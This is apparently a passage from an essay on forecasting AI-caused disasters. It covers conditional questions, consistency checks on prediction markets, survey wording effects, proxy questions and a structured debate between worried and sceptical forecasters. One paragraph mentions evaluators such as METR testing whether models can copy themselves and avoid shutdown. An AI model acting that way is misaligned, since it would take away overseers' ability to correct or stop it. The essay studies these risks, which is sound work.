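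Disaster forecasts often require answering conditional questions. AIRO, for example, asks its models how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year ago and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers who spoke to Alexander for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) thought it was still behind top superforecasters. The 1.42-fold rise in risk that AIRO attributes to faster progress therefore deserves less trust than a ForecastBench score would suggest.

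Researchers also cannot properly test an AI model's forecasts on past disasters, because a model trained on internet text has already learned about events such as the 2003 blackout. They can train a model only on text written before a disaster, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues that even sorting the training data by date does not reproduce the task of predicting events further ahead.

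### Checking forecasts for contradictions

Some forecasting errors can be detected without waiting for a disaster. A disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so the higher death toll can't be more likely. But in 2025, small markets on Manifold gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000.

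A trader could have made a certain profit from this by betting yes on 1,000 deaths for 55 and no on 10,000 deaths for 44, with each bet paying 100 if it won. At least one of the bets had to win, so the trader would have paid 99 and got back at least 100. Nobody had done this, which suggests the markets received little attention. The profit was also tiny, in play money, and possibly years away.

AIRO passes this test. Its forecasts for a catastrophe from any cause that kills a tenth of humanity, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, are higher at every date than its forecasts for one caused by AI. But the gap between the two grows oddly fast, from about 0.03 percentage points in the first 12 months to 0.63 by the end of 2030. If that gap is the risk from other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, their yearly risk would have to be about six times as high after the first year.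 Subtracting one median from another is only approximate, and AI could make other disasters more likely without being their direct cause. Still, the models' forecasts should come with an explanation for a jump that large.

Consistent forecasts can all be wrong. A forecaster who divides every probability by ten will pass most of these tests just as easily.

### How much does the wording matter?

Badly worded survey questions can mislead readers about what the results mean. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert in its LEAP survey gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030.

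Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, and so gives rapid progress no chance, would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute changed the report's wording after the criticism. The question concerned AI progress, so the error does not affect LEAP's forecast of a major harm event, but it shows how easily people can mistake a share of votes for a probability.

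The answer format can matter even more. The same critique describes an earlier survey by the institute in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. People who rarely think in tiny fractions of a percent may use 1% or 5% to mean "very unlikely".

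The effect is probably much smaller for near-term disasters, which most forecasters don't consider so remote. But it could matter for AIRO's higher thresholds if people had to forecast them. Researchers can check for it by giving each format to a random half of the survey panel and comparing the answers.

### Questions that settle sooner

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments work poorly for extreme risks because feedback comes slowly and good substitutes for it are hard to find. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find better substitutes. They collected 75 questions about nearer-term events whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk from AI.

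The answer to a useful question of this kind has to change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the three-year chance of an AI-caused outage at 14% and expects a survey of grid operators within a year. The forecast will rise to 22% if the survey finds that many operators rely on AI to rank alarms, and fall to 6% if it finds that few do. If both results are equally likely, the two forecasts average 14%, as they should. The survey would be far more informative than another year without an outage.

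Smaller losses are another substitute. Harford argues that they are worth forecasting because people can observe them and may learn something about larger risks. Suppose the two forecasters who gave AI disasters a 1% and a 5% yearly chance both meant losses above $1 billion. With the heavier of the two tails used earlier (k = 0.7), losses above $10 million are 25 times as common as losses above $1 billion. The first forecaster should then expect about one loss above $10 million every four years, and the second about five. A little over two years without one would favour the first forecaster by ten to one, compared with 56 years if only losses above $1 billion were counted.

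That works only if both forecasters accept the same tail. Suppose four AI-caused losses above $10 million occur every year. The first forecaster can explain them with k = 1.3 and the second with k = 0.95. Both forecasts fit the small losses but still differ fivefold on the large ones. The small losses may also have different causes from the large ones. For example, a growing number of $10 million frauds would be almost no evidence about the risk of a blackout.

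### Eight weeks of argument

Discussion might narrow a disagreement that the evidence can't settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an attempt to do this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

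The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups remained so far apart, because each could summarise the other's case well.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find models with dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

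Much of the disagreement was about which starting point to use for the forecasts. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. This is the reference class problem again, and eight weeks of discussion did not solve it. The sceptics said they would change their minds if AI behaved dangerously in the real world, so incidents like AISI's in July 2026 may reduce the disagreement more than further argument would.

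Near-term disasters look like an easier subject for such an exercise. LEAP's experts and superforecasters already agree closely on the chance of a major harm event, and the main unknown, the share due to AI, depends partly on facts that people can collect. But both groups underestimated AI progress, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

### Are the numbers worth stating?

In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), Harford criticises the fashion for summing up the risk from AI in one number, the "probability of doom". He doubts that exchanging these numbers is useful, and quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". People also make predictions for reasons other than accuracy. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, for example, built his reputation partly by advertising the forecasts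 that came true.

An accurate forecast may still not help people decide what to do. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave no serious thought to whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even with a perfect forecast, the company could not have known what to build. A single probability for "an AI disaster" has the same problem, because a utility can't use it to decide whether to buy spare transformers or to test software updates on a few machines first.

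That is a good argument for separate forecasts of outages, explosions and attacks, but a weaker one against giving probabilities. Decisions about precautions imply a probability even when nobody states one. If a utility declines to spend $10 million on a precaution against a $7 billion outage, it is acting as if the precaution has less than about a 1 in 700 chance of preventing one. Other people can challenge that figure if it is stated, but they can't show that a forecast is wrong if it only says a "major" disaster is "possible".

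Harford also values the process of forecasting because it makes experts and decision-makers think through what could happen. Readers get some of that benefit when a forecaster publishes the reasons. For example, someone who gives a 14% chance of a huge AI-caused outage within three years could add a range of 3% to 36% and explain that it comes from assuming AI causes between 2% and 30% of huge outages.

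The range shows how much the forecast could change with better information, but nobody can score it. If the outage doesn't happen, that result is consistent with both 3% and 36%. The forecaster still has to commit to one number, record the date, and keep the old forecast visible after revising it. Otherwise readers will see only the successes, as Babson's customers did.
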